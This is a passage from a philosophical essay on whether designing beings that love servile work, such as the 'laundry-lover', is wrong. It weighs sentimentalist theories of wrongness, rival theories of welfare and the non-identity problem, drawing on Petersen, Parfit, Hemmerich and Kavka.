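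Vallentyne finds versions that follow people's changing reactions more plausible for judging agents from their own point of view. We might well blame a drugged family less for commissioning a servant, but that doesn't make the commission acceptable.

Peter Railton's view, which the Stanford entry also describes, partly avoids this problem. He thinks that what is good or bad for someone depends on that person's own responses, and that cruelty is wrong because of its bad consequences, whatever onlookers feel. Cruelty therefore stays wrong after the drug, because its victims still hate the pain. The same reasoning explains why it is wrong to enslave someone unwilling, but it doesn't obviously apply to the laundry-lover, who hates nothing about her life.

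Other versions fix the standard to the reactions we actually have now, which philosophers call rigidifying. David Wiggins appeals to "the range of propensities that we actually have", and David Lewis considers a similar move. On these versions, creating the servants is still wrong after people take the drug, because the standard is our present disapproval rather than the drugged people's approval.

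This answer may be too easy. Lewis worried that people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and he concluded that rigidifying made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. The drugged people can rigidify too. Vallentyne points out that if each speaker's own society sets the standard, "wrong" works rather like "I" or "now". When we call the servants' creation wrong and a drugged man denies it, we could both be speaking truly, each by a different standard. Vallentyne mentions that we could instead fix the standard to the word's original users, but they may well have included people who shared Aristotle's view of slaves.

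Vallentyne's main objection is that a rigidified theory is no longer about reactions. He compares it with a theory on which we identify water as the clear stuff in our rivers, but water is H2O and would still be H2O if something else filled the rivers. Similarly, we use our disapproval to pick out some feature of acts, and wrongness is that feature. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes a related view on which our sentiments detect an external property, as our sense of warmth detects heat, and we can then discover what that property is. On such a view, if creating the servants is wrong, some feature of the arrangement makes it wrong, and we need to find out which.

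Vallentyne's argument depends on two properties being identical if nothing can have one without the other. In *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, Smith (2024) opposes identifying response-dependent properties with their grounds, the features that produce the response. Even if Smith is right, the observers must still be disapproving of something about the servants' creation.

### Ideal observers and merited responses

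A sentimentalist could instead ask how ideal observers, who are impartial and fully informed, would react. Whether the drug makes a difference then depends on the attitudes these observers start with. If we begin with drugged people and give them more information, they may go on approving. Koons argues that there are no "innocent" dispositions, untouched by upbringing and earlier moral commitments. Someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn meat-eating when fully informed, and someone else might not. Requiring the observers to start with sound moral attitudes would make the account circular.

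Suppose we redefine the observers as informed, impartial and benevolent. The drug can't affect them, but they may never have objected to the laundry-lover, since someone who cares only that people do well has little reason to object to a person who is thriving. In that case, the theory would pass the test but no longer support the verdict it was meant to preserve.

Hume offers a practical reason for correcting our feelings, which is that otherwise we would constantly contradict one another in society and conversation. This explains, without presupposing moral truths, why anyone would care about an impartial point of view. After the drug, however, nobody would disagree about the servants and the servants wouldn't complain, so people would have no such reason to reconsider.

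John McDowell and Wiggins are usually read as holding that an act is wrong if and only if it merits disapproval. On this view the drugged people have become blind to a wrong. Koons rejects most response-dependent theories but exempts this kind from his charge of relativism, since slavery could have merited outrage even when most people couldn't feel any. However, "merits" is itself an evaluative word, so the formula can't explain wrongness in non-evaluative terms. McDowell accepts this, calling the properties and the responses "siblings", neither of which comes before the other. The view may be the best account of how moral concepts work, but we can't use it to determine whether making the laundry-lover merits disapproval.

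For Diamond, the result depends on how much the drug removes. If drugged people still name their children and bury their dead, we can criticise them much as she criticises slaveholders. If they have lost all fellow feeling, she would admit that her approach would not persuade them. But she also thinks we can condemn callousness without having reasons that would move everyone, "no matter how devoid of all human imagination or sympathy", so we could still condemn what they did. The stronger relational claim has a worse result, because if the drug also stopped people responding to the laundry-lover as someone, she would lose her moral status, and they could burn her with the iron without wronging her.

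### The servant nobody loves

People could fail to respond to a being even without a drug. Suppose a laundry-lover works alone in a hotel basement. The guests don't know she exists, and the few staff who do can't stand her humming.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, explains why relationships seem too weak to protect her. He accepts that some relationships, such as being someone's parent, create moral reasons, but only for the people in them, whereas properties such as sentience create reasons for everyone. He is discussing the idea that people with severe cognitive disabilities have a special claim on us because they are fellow humans. If that were the whole basis of their claim, Martians would have no reason to treat them better than animals with similar capacities, except out of respect for the humans who cared about them, as with other people's pets. By the same reasoning, a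 stranger would have to be kind to a family's laundry-lover only for the family's sake, and would have no such reason to be kind to the one in the basement, who has no family.

A relationalist can reply that the relevant relation is inclusion in shared practices, which doesn't require affection or even acquaintance. When an unknown body washes up on a beach, people try to find out the person's name, and they bury the body even if they can't. Practices like this cover strangers and orphans, and they would cover the woman in the basement too if people treated servants in general as fellow human beings. This seems a good answer for a neglected individual, but it doesn't help a kind of being that people have never included in such practices.

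The relationalist can also question whether realists protect the unloved any better. Diamond notes that philosophers who argue from equality claim to give reasons that apply to anyone, "Martian or human being", but she finds their arguments far less compelling than the sight of Orwell's soldier. A hotel manager who feels nothing for the servant can grant that she is sentient and still ask why he should care. The realist can reply that an argument may be sound even if it fails to persuade him, and that scalding the servant would hurt her whether or not he cared.

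The relationalist may then ask why pain should matter morally when squareness doesn't. Perhaps we count pain as a reason only because we already respond to it with pity. Koons thinks creatures with no benevolence would never have developed morality, but he denies it follows that feelings make particular moral claims true. Our concern for others may explain why we ask whether a servant is in pain without determining the answer or making it acceptable to hurt her once we stop caring.

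I think the realist is probably right about pain, while Diamond's view is more plausible about names and funerals. A corpse feels nothing, and it is hard to find a property of it that explains why we bury it and don't eat it. On this view, the basement servant's claim not to be scalded doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, but some of the respect due to her might depend on what people's practices have made count as respectful.

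### Whether the repugnance fits

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish the reactions people have from the reactions that fit. On their view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* summarises it, something is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it, and making people laugh is not enough. An emotion fits if its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may fit, even if it is petty of you to feel it.

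An emotion can therefore fit its object even if it would be wrong to feel it. A racist joke, for example, can be funny even if it is wrong to be amused by it. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that an emotion doesn't fit its object from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. Yao describes them as warning against confusing whether an emotion is morally proper with whether it represents its object accurately.

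People could easily confuse whether repugnance at contented servants is good to feel with whether it is fitting. If flinching from a servant who loves doing laundry insults her, that is a reason to hide the flinch or try not to feel it, but it doesn't settle whether something is wrong with the arrangement. People who lost the repugnance might also start to tolerate ordinary slavery. That is a reason to want to keep the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is fitting, just as a demon's threat to hurt you unless you admire it gives you a reason to want to admire it without making the demon admirable.

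Whether the repugnance fits depends on what it presents the arrangement as being. If I am angry with a friend for revealing a secret, my anger presents him as having wronged me. If the repugnance is anger on the servant's behalf, it fits only if someone has wronged her, so we can't use its fittingness to show that someone has. If it is closer to disgust, it might fit even if no one has been wronged, just as eating slugs is disgusting but permissible.

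Koons argues that no particular feeling marks out moral wrongs. He describes a Tibetan monk who survived an attack in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery, and who felt sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Anger would have been just as appropriate, but anger can also be an appropriate response to incompetence. Prinz replies that blame includes a range of emotions that varies with context. Even so, we couldn't tell from the emotion alone whether we were responding to a wrong.

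A sentimentalist could still say that fittingness also depends on reactions. Adam Smith thought the only precise measure of fittingness was the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator. But Vallentyne argues that in a plausible theory the observers must respond to some attribute of the act, since otherwise their disapproval would be random. So Smith's spectator would have to disapprove of something about how the laundry-lover's life goes, what her makers did, or the power other people have over her.

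## The welfare of a being whose wants were designed

If an impartial spectator disapproved of the laundry-lover's life, it might be because the life is bad for her. She would disagree, since she loves the work and there is plenty of it. To find out who is right, we need to know what makes a life good for the person living it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that on all the major theories, welfare depends at least partly on mental life. People who choose a being's pleasures and wants therefore have an unusual amount of influence over how well its life goes.

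Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionism, which ties a good life to developing the capacities of one's nature, and L. W. Sumner's theory of authentic happiness don't fit neatly into any of these.

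### Pleasure

Hedonism implies that the laundry-lover has high welfare, because every pile of warm towels delights her and she has towels to fold all day. If she also avoids pain and boredom, her life may be better than most of ours.

On the theory Parfit calls preference-hedonism, the more pleasant of two experiences is the one the person prefers, so the smell of clean cotton could be a great pleasure for her if she likes it enough. He argues that drinking when thirsty, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common. They are all pleasures because people want these experiences while they are having them. Petersen makes a similar point about sewage workers designed to enjoy the smell of sewage. Hydrogen sulphide is disgusting to humans, but nothing about the molecule makes it disgusting to everyone.

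Critics of hedonism often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone a lifetime of delightful experiences while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just seem to do them. The laundry-lover actually washes clothes that other people wear, so the usual reason for rejecting hedonism isn't a reason to think her life goes badly.

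### Adding up desires

Desire theorists hold that her welfare depends on whether she gets what she wants. Since people want many things and get only some of them, a desire theorist needs a rule for combining the results. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, compares four such rules. One of them, which he calls differentialism, adds the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtracts the strengths of the frustrated ones:

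> W = Σ D(x)·S(x) − Σ D(x)·(1 − S(x))

W is the person's welfare and D(x) is how strongly she wants x. S(x) is 1 if she gets x and 0 if she doesn't.

An ordinary person might want to bring up her children well (strength 10), publish a novel (8), and live by the sea (6). The numbers are invented. She brings up her children well and lives by the sea, but nobody will publish the novel, so her score is 10 + 6 − 8 = 8. The servant's only desire is to do laundry, and its strength is 24, equal to the ordinary person's three desires combined. The servant satisfies it, so she scores 24 and is three times as well off by this measure. If her makers had set the strength at 48, she would have scored 48 for doing the same laundry.

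The other three rules give different totals but don't change who comes out ahead.

| Rule | Ordinary person | Servant, strength 24 | Servant, strength 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add satisfied desires only (totalism) | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated (differentialism) | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| Satisfied as a share of all desires (proportionalism) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract frustrated desires only (anti-frustrationism) | −8 | 0 | 0 |

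Under proportionalism, doubling the desire does not increase welfare, but anyone who wants very little and gets it has maximum welfare. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day. She does, so proportionalism implies that nobody could be better off than she is.

Doubling a desire also doubles the harm of frustrating it. If there is a nine in ten chance that the servant will have laundry to do, her expected score under differentialism is 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 24, or 19.2. Doubling the desire raises it to 38.4. A stronger desire raises the expected score whenever satisfaction is more likely than frustration, and makers who also control the supply of laundry can be confident that it is.

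A desire theorist could question what the 48 measures. We can tell how strong the ordinary person's desires are from what she would give up for them; she would leave the sea for her children, for example. A being with only one desire never has to choose between desires, so if a desire's strength is only its rank among the being's desires, 24 and 48 don't differ. If we instead measure strength by how hard the being would work to get to the laundry, the doubling is real, but it is less obvious that someone who would work twice as hard for a thing gets twice as much good from it.

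### Welfare on the cheap

Even if the numbers are rough, many people will think the servant's score came too easily. We usually have to change the world to improve someone's life, for example by finding them a publisher or a house by the sea. Preference-engineering lets makers leave the world as it is and produce someone who wants it that way. Perhaps a score achieved this easily doesn't measure real welfare.

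Parfit has a case that supports this suspicion. Someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you satisfy at once from an ample supply. The desire and the injection are neither pleasant nor painful, although the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted, mainly because you have to carry the drug around. If we measure your welfare by adding up your desires, the strong desire you satisfy each morning soon outweighs your mild regret, and the person who addicted you has done you a favour. Parfit thinks it is in no way better for you to have and satisfy these desires.

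He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This deals with the addict but gives the wrong answer about pain. Someone in agony badly wants it to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire, since they wouldn't have it if they weren't in agony. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that the agony wasn't bad for them.

Parfit thinks it is better to count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a considerable part of it. If you don't want to live as an addict, satisfying your craving each morning doesn't make your life better, however strong the craving is. But the laundry-lover fares no worse on a global theory, because she wants her life as a whole to be full of laundry and has never wanted anything else. Her makers could give her a global desire as easily as a local one.

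Parfit adds that we should also count the preferences someone would have had in the other lives open to them. If the laundry-lover would have been only mildly glad to be a nurse but is very glad to do laundry, laundry is better for her. If the reverse is true, nursing would have been better, even if she never regrets the laundry. So the theory gives us grounds to criticize makers whose servant would have been gladder in another life, but not makers who designed her to be gladdest doing laundry.

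*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, but would raise their lifetime well-being. It suggests that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments they have now. This case is more like the addict's than the laundry-lover's, because she had no earlier attachments to honour when her makers gave her a love of laundry.

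A desire theorist can also limit which desires count. Hemmerich reports that Chris Heathwood distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to bring it about, and counts only desires that involve attraction. The addict's desires may fail this test, if the syringe has no appeal and he just finds himself reaching for it. The laundry-lover is attracted to laundry, so her desire still counts.

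Hemmerich's own examples are harder to exclude. At school, a friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation linking several basic mathematical constants, and he wanted it to be true because it was beautiful. The equation was already true, so a desire theorist who counts this desire has to say that Hemmerich's life improved the moment he formed it, apart from any pleasure he later took in it. He also imagines Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70, then one to live past 65, then 60. It seems absurd that each new desire makes her better off.

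If desires like these count towards welfare, the makers could design someone who longs for 396 and 575 to add up to 971, instead of someone who longs to do laundry. Her desire would always be satisfied, so her welfare would be guaranteed. Desire theorists sometimes accept odd results about eccentrics, such as John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass. Hemmerich replies that it is harder to accept that you would be better off if you started to care about such sums.

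I find this convincing as an objection to adding up desires, but much less so as an objection to the laundry-lover's life. She enjoys herself and spends her days doing something, while the woman who longs for a correct sum need not do either.

### If only frustration counts

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) takes the more radical view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference at all. If he is right, makers benefit nobody by creating a desire and then satisfying it, and only frustrated desires affect the total. The ordinary person scores −8 because of the novel, while the servant scores 0, as does a person who never exists.

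On this rule, the makers can't defend creating the servant by pointing to her happiness, since it adds nothing to the zero she would have had by not existing. That may appeal to someone who thought the makers were escaping blame. But the woman with the unpublished novel fares worse under the same rule. Hemmerich notes that Fehige accepts that a life with even one unsatisfied preference is not worth living. Anyone who adopts the rule to explain what is wrong with making contented servants therefore has a stronger objection to having children.

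The rule also changes what a careful designer should aim for. With a nine in ten chance of laundry, a desire of strength 24 has an expected score of −2.4, and doubling the strength makes the score −4.8. Strong desires can only do harm, so the makers should give the servant a weak desire or none.

Peter Singer, who once tentatively held a similar view, suggested adding a fixed allowance for a normal amount of frustration. With an allowance of 10, the ordinary person would score 2 and the servant 10, so both would have lives worth living, but the servant would still score higher. Hemmerich reports that Singer conceded the allowance looks ad hoc.

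Hemmerich rejects the rule that only frustration counts, partly because of a case about freedom. Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that would permanently remove her wish for freedom. Her other desires would be satisfied equally well in prison or outside. Under the rule, she should take the pill, because it is certain to work. Hemmerich finds this absurd and says that none of the other three rules implies it.

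The other rules handle Beth's case better because she already wants freedom. If that desire has a strength of 10, differentialism gives her a score of 10 if she escapes, −10 if she stays and still wants to leave, and 0 if she takes the pill. A prisoner whose makers never gave her the desire starts at 0, and locking her up doesn't lower her score. Her makers could raise it by giving her a desire for freedom and releasing her. They could raise it just as much by keeping her locked up, giving her an equally strong desire to do laundry, and letting her do it. Anyone who thinks one of these improvements is better than the other is not measuring welfare only by the strength of satisfied desires.

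### Wants that fit the options

Perhaps the problem is where the desires came from. Philosophers and economists have long worried about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox neither intends nor notices the change. Elster asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if their lack of options has already shaped those wants.

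The economist Amartya Sen applied the worry to poverty. He argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their happiness hides how badly off they are. One of his examples is a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty of the widows, who were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for years, earned less than the men, and seemed to accept this as the way things were.

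The usual complaint about adaptive preferences doesn't apply to the laundry-lover. The complaint is that the person has lost an option, or has suppressed a wish for it, and would want it if it came within reach. The fox would eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch, and Jayamma would presumably have taken a man's wage if the kiln had offered it. But if someone offered the laundry-lover a university place, she would turn it down and go back to the ironing. Her preference doesn't depend on her options, and she has no earlier wish that it replaced.

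Serene Khader's definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) has the same gap. She defines an adaptive preference as, roughly, one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. The laundry-lover's preference wouldn't change in better conditions. The definition could still fit part of her case if a life of laundry is inconsistent with flourishing, but whether it is inconsistent is what we are trying to find out.

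The makers knew what work there would be and chose her wants to match. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. Preference-engineering is equally deliberate, but somebody else does the training. The makers may cite her contentment in favour of the arrangement, but they would have made her content with almost any arrangement. Her contentment is therefore poor evidence that they chose a good one, though they may have.

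Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that they differ from the fox's because the person endorses them. Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), denies that a preference loses its importance just because it is adaptive. If they are right about people who have adapted to hardship, it is hard to see why the laundry-lover's preference should count for less, provided she endorses it when she thinks it over.

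Elizabeth Barnes makes a related point in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others discount this by saying that they have merely adapted. Barnes objects that this assumes disability makes a life worse, when the testimony is evidence about whether it does. The laundry-lover could make the same objection to anyone who dismisses her report that her life goes well. Her testimony is weaker evidence, though, because she, unlike disabled people, was designed to report that she is content.

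Sen and Nussbaum could point to hunger, illness and low wages, so they didn't have to rely on suspicion of where the preferences came from. To make a similar case about the laundry-lover, a critic has to say what she is missing.

### Sumner's authentic happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner tries to answer Sen's worry while still holding that a person's welfare depends on her own point of view. He holds that welfare consists in authentic happiness, and he understands happiness largely as being satisfied with one's life. To be authentic, happiness must be informed, so that it doesn't rest on ignorance or mistakes that would matter to the person, and autonomous, so that the values behind it are her own and not the product of brainwashing or similar conditioning.

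The laundry-lover can easily meet the first condition. Her makers can tell her who they are and why they made her this way, and if she is still satisfied, her happiness is informed. Truman Burbank's happiness isn't informed, because he would be horrified to learn that his wife is an actress.

The second condition is harder to apply. If it requires that her values come from a process that leaves her able to think critically about them, she meets it, since Petersen stipulates that she can reflect on her wants. If it requires that nobody else implanted her values, she fails it. But Petersen gives an argument that makes this stricter reading harder to accept. He imagines that natural selection, in the far future, produces people who enjoy helping others above everything else, and that a machine then builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. On the stricter reading, the two could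 live indistinguishable lives and feel the same about them, but only the one with the natural ancestry would be doing well. Sumner could accept that history matters in this way, but it seems an odd thing for welfare to depend on.

If she fails the test, we can't use her own satisfaction to measure her welfare, but it doesn't follow that her life is bad. We can judge how a brainwashed cult member is doing by asking what they cared about before they joined, or what they would say if they recovered. The laundry-lover has no earlier or recovered self to ask, and Sumner's theory doesn't supply another measure, so we don't know how well off she is.

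### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures are better in kind than others. He ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of mere sensation, and thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the laundry-lover is a satisfied fool, she may have much pleasure and still have a poor life. Petersen thinks this is most people's main objection to designing servants, whether they put it in Mill's terms, Kant's or Aristotle's.

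Mill's test for which of two pleasures is higher is to ask people who have experienced both. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, it is the higher pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. A different test would count a pleasure as lower if it is just a strong, built-in response to something, but Petersen points out that an artificial person designed with Socrates' taste for philosophy would then have only lower pleasures.

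Petersen replies that the ranking depends on how the judges are built. The laundry-lover might sit through a good production of Shakespeare, enjoy it, and still prefer laundry. If each person's ranking settles what is higher for that person, then laundry is one of her higher pleasures. Letting the majority decide is worse, because the result then depends on how many people of each kind there are. Suppose that 1,000 people know both pleasures well and 900 of them prefer Shakespeare. If a manufacturer then builds 1,000 laundry-lovers and shows them Shakespeare, laundry wins the vote by 1,100 to 900 and becomes the higher pleasure for everyone, including the 900 who prefer Shakespeare.

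A Millian can object to letting designed beings judge which pleasures are better. Mill wanted judges who are equally capable of appreciating both pleasures, and someone built to take overwhelming pleasure in laundry may not be able to fully appreciate Shakespeare. But most humans can't fully appreciate laundry either. A judge who could fully appreciate both would probably have to be designed, and the designer would decide how much she liked each.

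Mill also had an explanation for people who know the higher pleasures and settle for lower ones. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, easily killed by hostile influences or neglect. For the Deltas, the hostile influence is the conditioning that teaches them as infants to shrink from books and roses. The laundry-lover still has the capacity, since she can enjoy the play, but she likes something else more.

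The better reply is to treat the judges as witnesses. Their preference doesn't make a pleasure higher, but their experience lets them notice that it is. A manufacturer then couldn't make laundry a higher pleasure by designing a thousand servants to prefer it, because their preference would reflect their design and give us no evidence about laundry. But humans got their own preferences from evolution and upbringing, and Mill would have to explain why those make for better witnesses. He would also have to say what the witnesses notice about poetry, and then he could no longer leave the question to them.

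### Goods she may not want

Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants them. Parfit's sample list of good things includes being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, raising children well, knowing things and appreciating what is truly beautiful. The bad things include being deceived, being manipulated, and being deprived of liberty or dignity. On such a theory, makers can't improve someone's welfare just by changing what she wants, which is why it appeals to people who think desire theories make welfare too easy to achieve.

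In Parfit's version of Rawls's grass-counter example, a man prefers to count blades of grass even though he knows he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics. On a pure desire theory, a life of counting grass could be better for him. People who can't believe this have a reason to think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't.

The laundry-lover does better than the grass-counter because other people need clean clothes, while nobody needs a count of blades of grass. She is also free to have other goods. Petersen sees no reason why she shouldn't binge on laundry and then turn to Shakespeare or Mahler for a while, much as humans go to concerts after dinner. She could have friends and be kind to them. If she does all that, she has most of what is on the list, with laundry as her job.

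Petersen also considers a harder case, in which the designed being cheerfully spends her whole life working in a twenty-four-hour laundry and never does anything else. A list theorist will say that she is missing a lot. Petersen answers that clean laundry may not seem like much of an achievement in the big picture, but neither do anyone else's ambitions. This argument proves too much, because curing a disease and counting grass are equally insignificant on the scale of the galaxy, yet we have no trouble saying which is the more worthwhile career.

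A better defence is that the missing goods would not benefit her. If the family made her give up a day's laundry every week to attend art lectures that bored her, it is hard to believe that her life would go better. Parfit mentions a theory that could explain why. Perhaps neither pleasure nor the goods on the list are worth much alone, and what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love, rational activity and beauty while strongly wanting them.

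On this combined theory, the woman in the twenty-four-hour laundry is hard to help because the things she wants have little value, and more valuable things wouldn't benefit her unless she wanted them. The theory explains better than the others how someone could get everything she asks for and still have a poor life. It also places the fault in her design, since her makers could have made her love something on the list. But they may not have harmed her, because a servant with other loves might have been someone else.

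But the explanation depends on which goods are on the list. She has become very good at a difficult job, and she notices things about linen that other people miss. If these count as developing her abilities and being aware of beauty, she has some of the goods and loves them. A critic who leaves them off the list should explain why a potter's eye for glaze counts and her eye for linen doesn't.

### Living up to one's nature

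Perfectionists have an answer of sorts, since they base the whole list on the idea that a good life develops the capacities that belong to one's nature. Aristotle thought that a human being does well by reasoning well, as a flute-player does well by playing the flute well. On this view, designing a human being to care only about laundry would lead her away from her own good.

Petersen points out that this won't work for a being with no nature except the one its designers gave it. If a thing does well by performing its function, and its function is laundry, then it flourishes by doing laundry. The same might be true of a servant built from synthetic DNA, if she differs enough from humans to be another kind of being. A perfectionist can reply that she also belongs to the kind of beings who can reason, and that what is good for such beings doesn't depend on who made them or why.

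*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) applies an account of this sort, drawn from Aristotle and his successors, to AI systems. On this account, rational agents can flourish in many ways, but they generally need the freedom to pursue their own projects, which should reflect the complexity of their capabilities and support a sense of self-worth. They also need protection from arbitrary interference. The laundry-lover has a project and may think well of herself for doing it superbly, but she lacks one that uses most of her mind.

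The makers could fix that by giving her more demanding work, such as restoring antique lace, which takes knowledge of chemistry and history. Or they could give her a less capable mind. If flourishing means matching activities to capacities, the less intelligent servant has the better life, and the World State is right to starve its Epsilons of oxygen before sending them to work in the sewers. Mustapha Mond makes much the same argument about his Alphas on Cyprus.

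Perfectionists can avoid this by ranking the capacities themselves, so that a life of complex thought is better than a life of simple tasks, however well each life suits the one living it. The dulled servant then has a poor life, but so does every dog, and ordinary human lives would look poor next to those of beings who could think far better than we do. Someone might accept all of that, but then what is wrong with the laundry-lover's life is also wrong, to a lesser degree, with everyone's.

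None of these theories implies that service itself is bad for her. Petersen observes that makers could design servants who want to paint great works of art, prove difficult theorems for their employers, or look after children, which many human nannies find deeply fulfilling. A servant who spends her life proving theorems on request, and loves it, would have knowledge, rational activity and a project worthy of her mind. She would do well on every theory here that gives a clear answer except Fehige's, on which she would merely do no worse than if she had never existed. People who still recoil from making her must be objecting to something other than how her life goes.

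## Whether creating a contented servant harms it

An obvious objection is that the laundry-lover's makers could have given her better desires, such as a love of sculpture. Petersen asks whom this wrongs. She did not exist before she had her desires, so her makers never had the chance to give her better ones. If they had pressed the button for a sculptor, a sculptor would have existed instead of her.

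### The argument that there is no victim

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. An act is wrong only if it harms someone.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Without the design, the servant would never have existed.
4. Her life is worth living, so she is no worse off than if she had never existed.
5. Making her harms nobody else.
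6. So making her harms nobody, and it isn't wrong.

Premise 1 is a version of what philosophers call the person-affecting intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives Parfit's wording, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Premise 5 only sets aside any effects the servant's existence might have on other people.

The argument also applies to a servant who dislikes her work. Suppose a design goes wrong and the new servant hates laundry but enjoys her evenings enough to be glad she is alive. By the same reasoning, her makers haven't harmed her. Most people will want to condemn making her, and a reply to the argument could justify that without showing that the happy servant's makers did anything wrong. If a servant's life were so bad that it would have been better for her never to exist, premise 4 would be false and the argument would not apply.

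IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of technology, published a reconstruction of Petersen's case. It starts from the premise that it isn't wrong for a person to have her deepest desires satisfied, and concludes that it isn't wrong to create a person whose deepest desire is to serve. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it may be fine to give an addict his injection and still wrong to have addicted him. Petersen therefore needs an argument that creating the servant is different. One difference is that the servant, unlike the addict, didn't exist before she was given her desire.

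A critic could argue that the servant exists before her desires do. If engineers can load a robot body with either a sculptor's program or a launderer's, and the servant is that body, then loading the launderer's program harms her. Petersen replies that taking the body apart before anyone had programmed it would then harm her too, which he finds absurd. He seems right about a machine that nobody has ever switched on, but embryos are a harder case. A Delta embryo that got all its oxygen would plausibly have grown into the same person with a better brain, so the World State can't claim that he owes his existence to the shortage. Petersen agrees that it is wrong to engineer a particular person into a less fulfilling life than they would otherwise have had.

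### Kavka's slave child

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that makes this kind of argument look much more troubling. As *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells it, a couple want to buy a yacht for $50,000. They get the money by agreeing to have a child and hand him over as a slave, under a contract they know they can't revoke. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy's life isn't horrendous, he would insist it is worth living, and he doesn't wish he had never been born.

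The couple's conduct seems outrageous, at first because of what they did to the boy. But Kavka points out in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that who will exist depends heavily on the conditions in which people procreate. If the couple had turned down the contract and had a child anyway, they would very probably have conceived at a different moment, from a different sperm, and had a different child. The boy's life is worth living, and without the contract he would almost certainly not have had it. This is the non-identity problem, in which an act seems to wrong someone who is glad to exist and would not have existed without it. Petersen finds the same problem in *Rumpelstiltskin*. The miller's daughter promises away her firstborn, but without the promise she would never have married the king, so that child would never have existed.

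Almost nobody believes that the couple are innocent, so at least one of the premises is probably false. Kavka's case doesn't show which one, and the verdict on the laundry-lover depends on which it is. The argument could fail for the slave child without failing for her, because a master owns him, while she can leave whenever she likes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to Kavka's case that denies premise 3, and it works only because the boy could have been free. It was physically possible for the couple to refuse the contract and still conceive at the very same moment, in which case the same boy would have existed and been free. That was extremely unlikely, but before they decided, it was about as unlikely that they would conceive him after signing, because nobody could have predicted the exact moment. He would have done better if they had refused, so if this reasoning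 works, the contract was worse for him. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the laundry-lover, at least if her desires are part of what makes her the person she is, because her makers could not have produced her without them.

David Boonin, by contrast, accepts that the couple do nothing wrong. People whose lives go badly have usually been made worse off by something, and he thinks we find it hard to keep in mind that this isn't true in these cases. The reply in the encyclopedia is that philosophers have kept this in mind since Parfit and still think such choices are wrong. Boonin's position is easier to accept about the laundry-lover, because her life isn't going badly.

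### Replacing a life and adding one

Even if making the laundry-lover harms nobody, it might be worse than making someone else. Suppose a sculptor's welfare would be 90 and the laundry-lover's 60, on a scale where 0 is a life no better or worse than no life at all. Theories of welfare disagree about how to measure the laundry-lover's welfare.

| Choice | If the makers don't make the servant | If they do |
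|---|---|---|
| Replacement: the machine can make only one person | A sculptor at 90 | A laundry-lover at 60 |
| Addition: the sculptor will exist anyway | A sculptor at 90 | A sculptor at 90 and a laundry-lover at 60 |

In the replacement case, the makers create a life at 60 instead of one at 90. Petersen thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would surely choose the better life, and that Kantians and Aristotelians would at least permit that choice. He allows that pressing the laundry button may be wrong here. The addition case is much harder to fault, because the sculptor loses nothing and the world gains someone who is glad to be alive.

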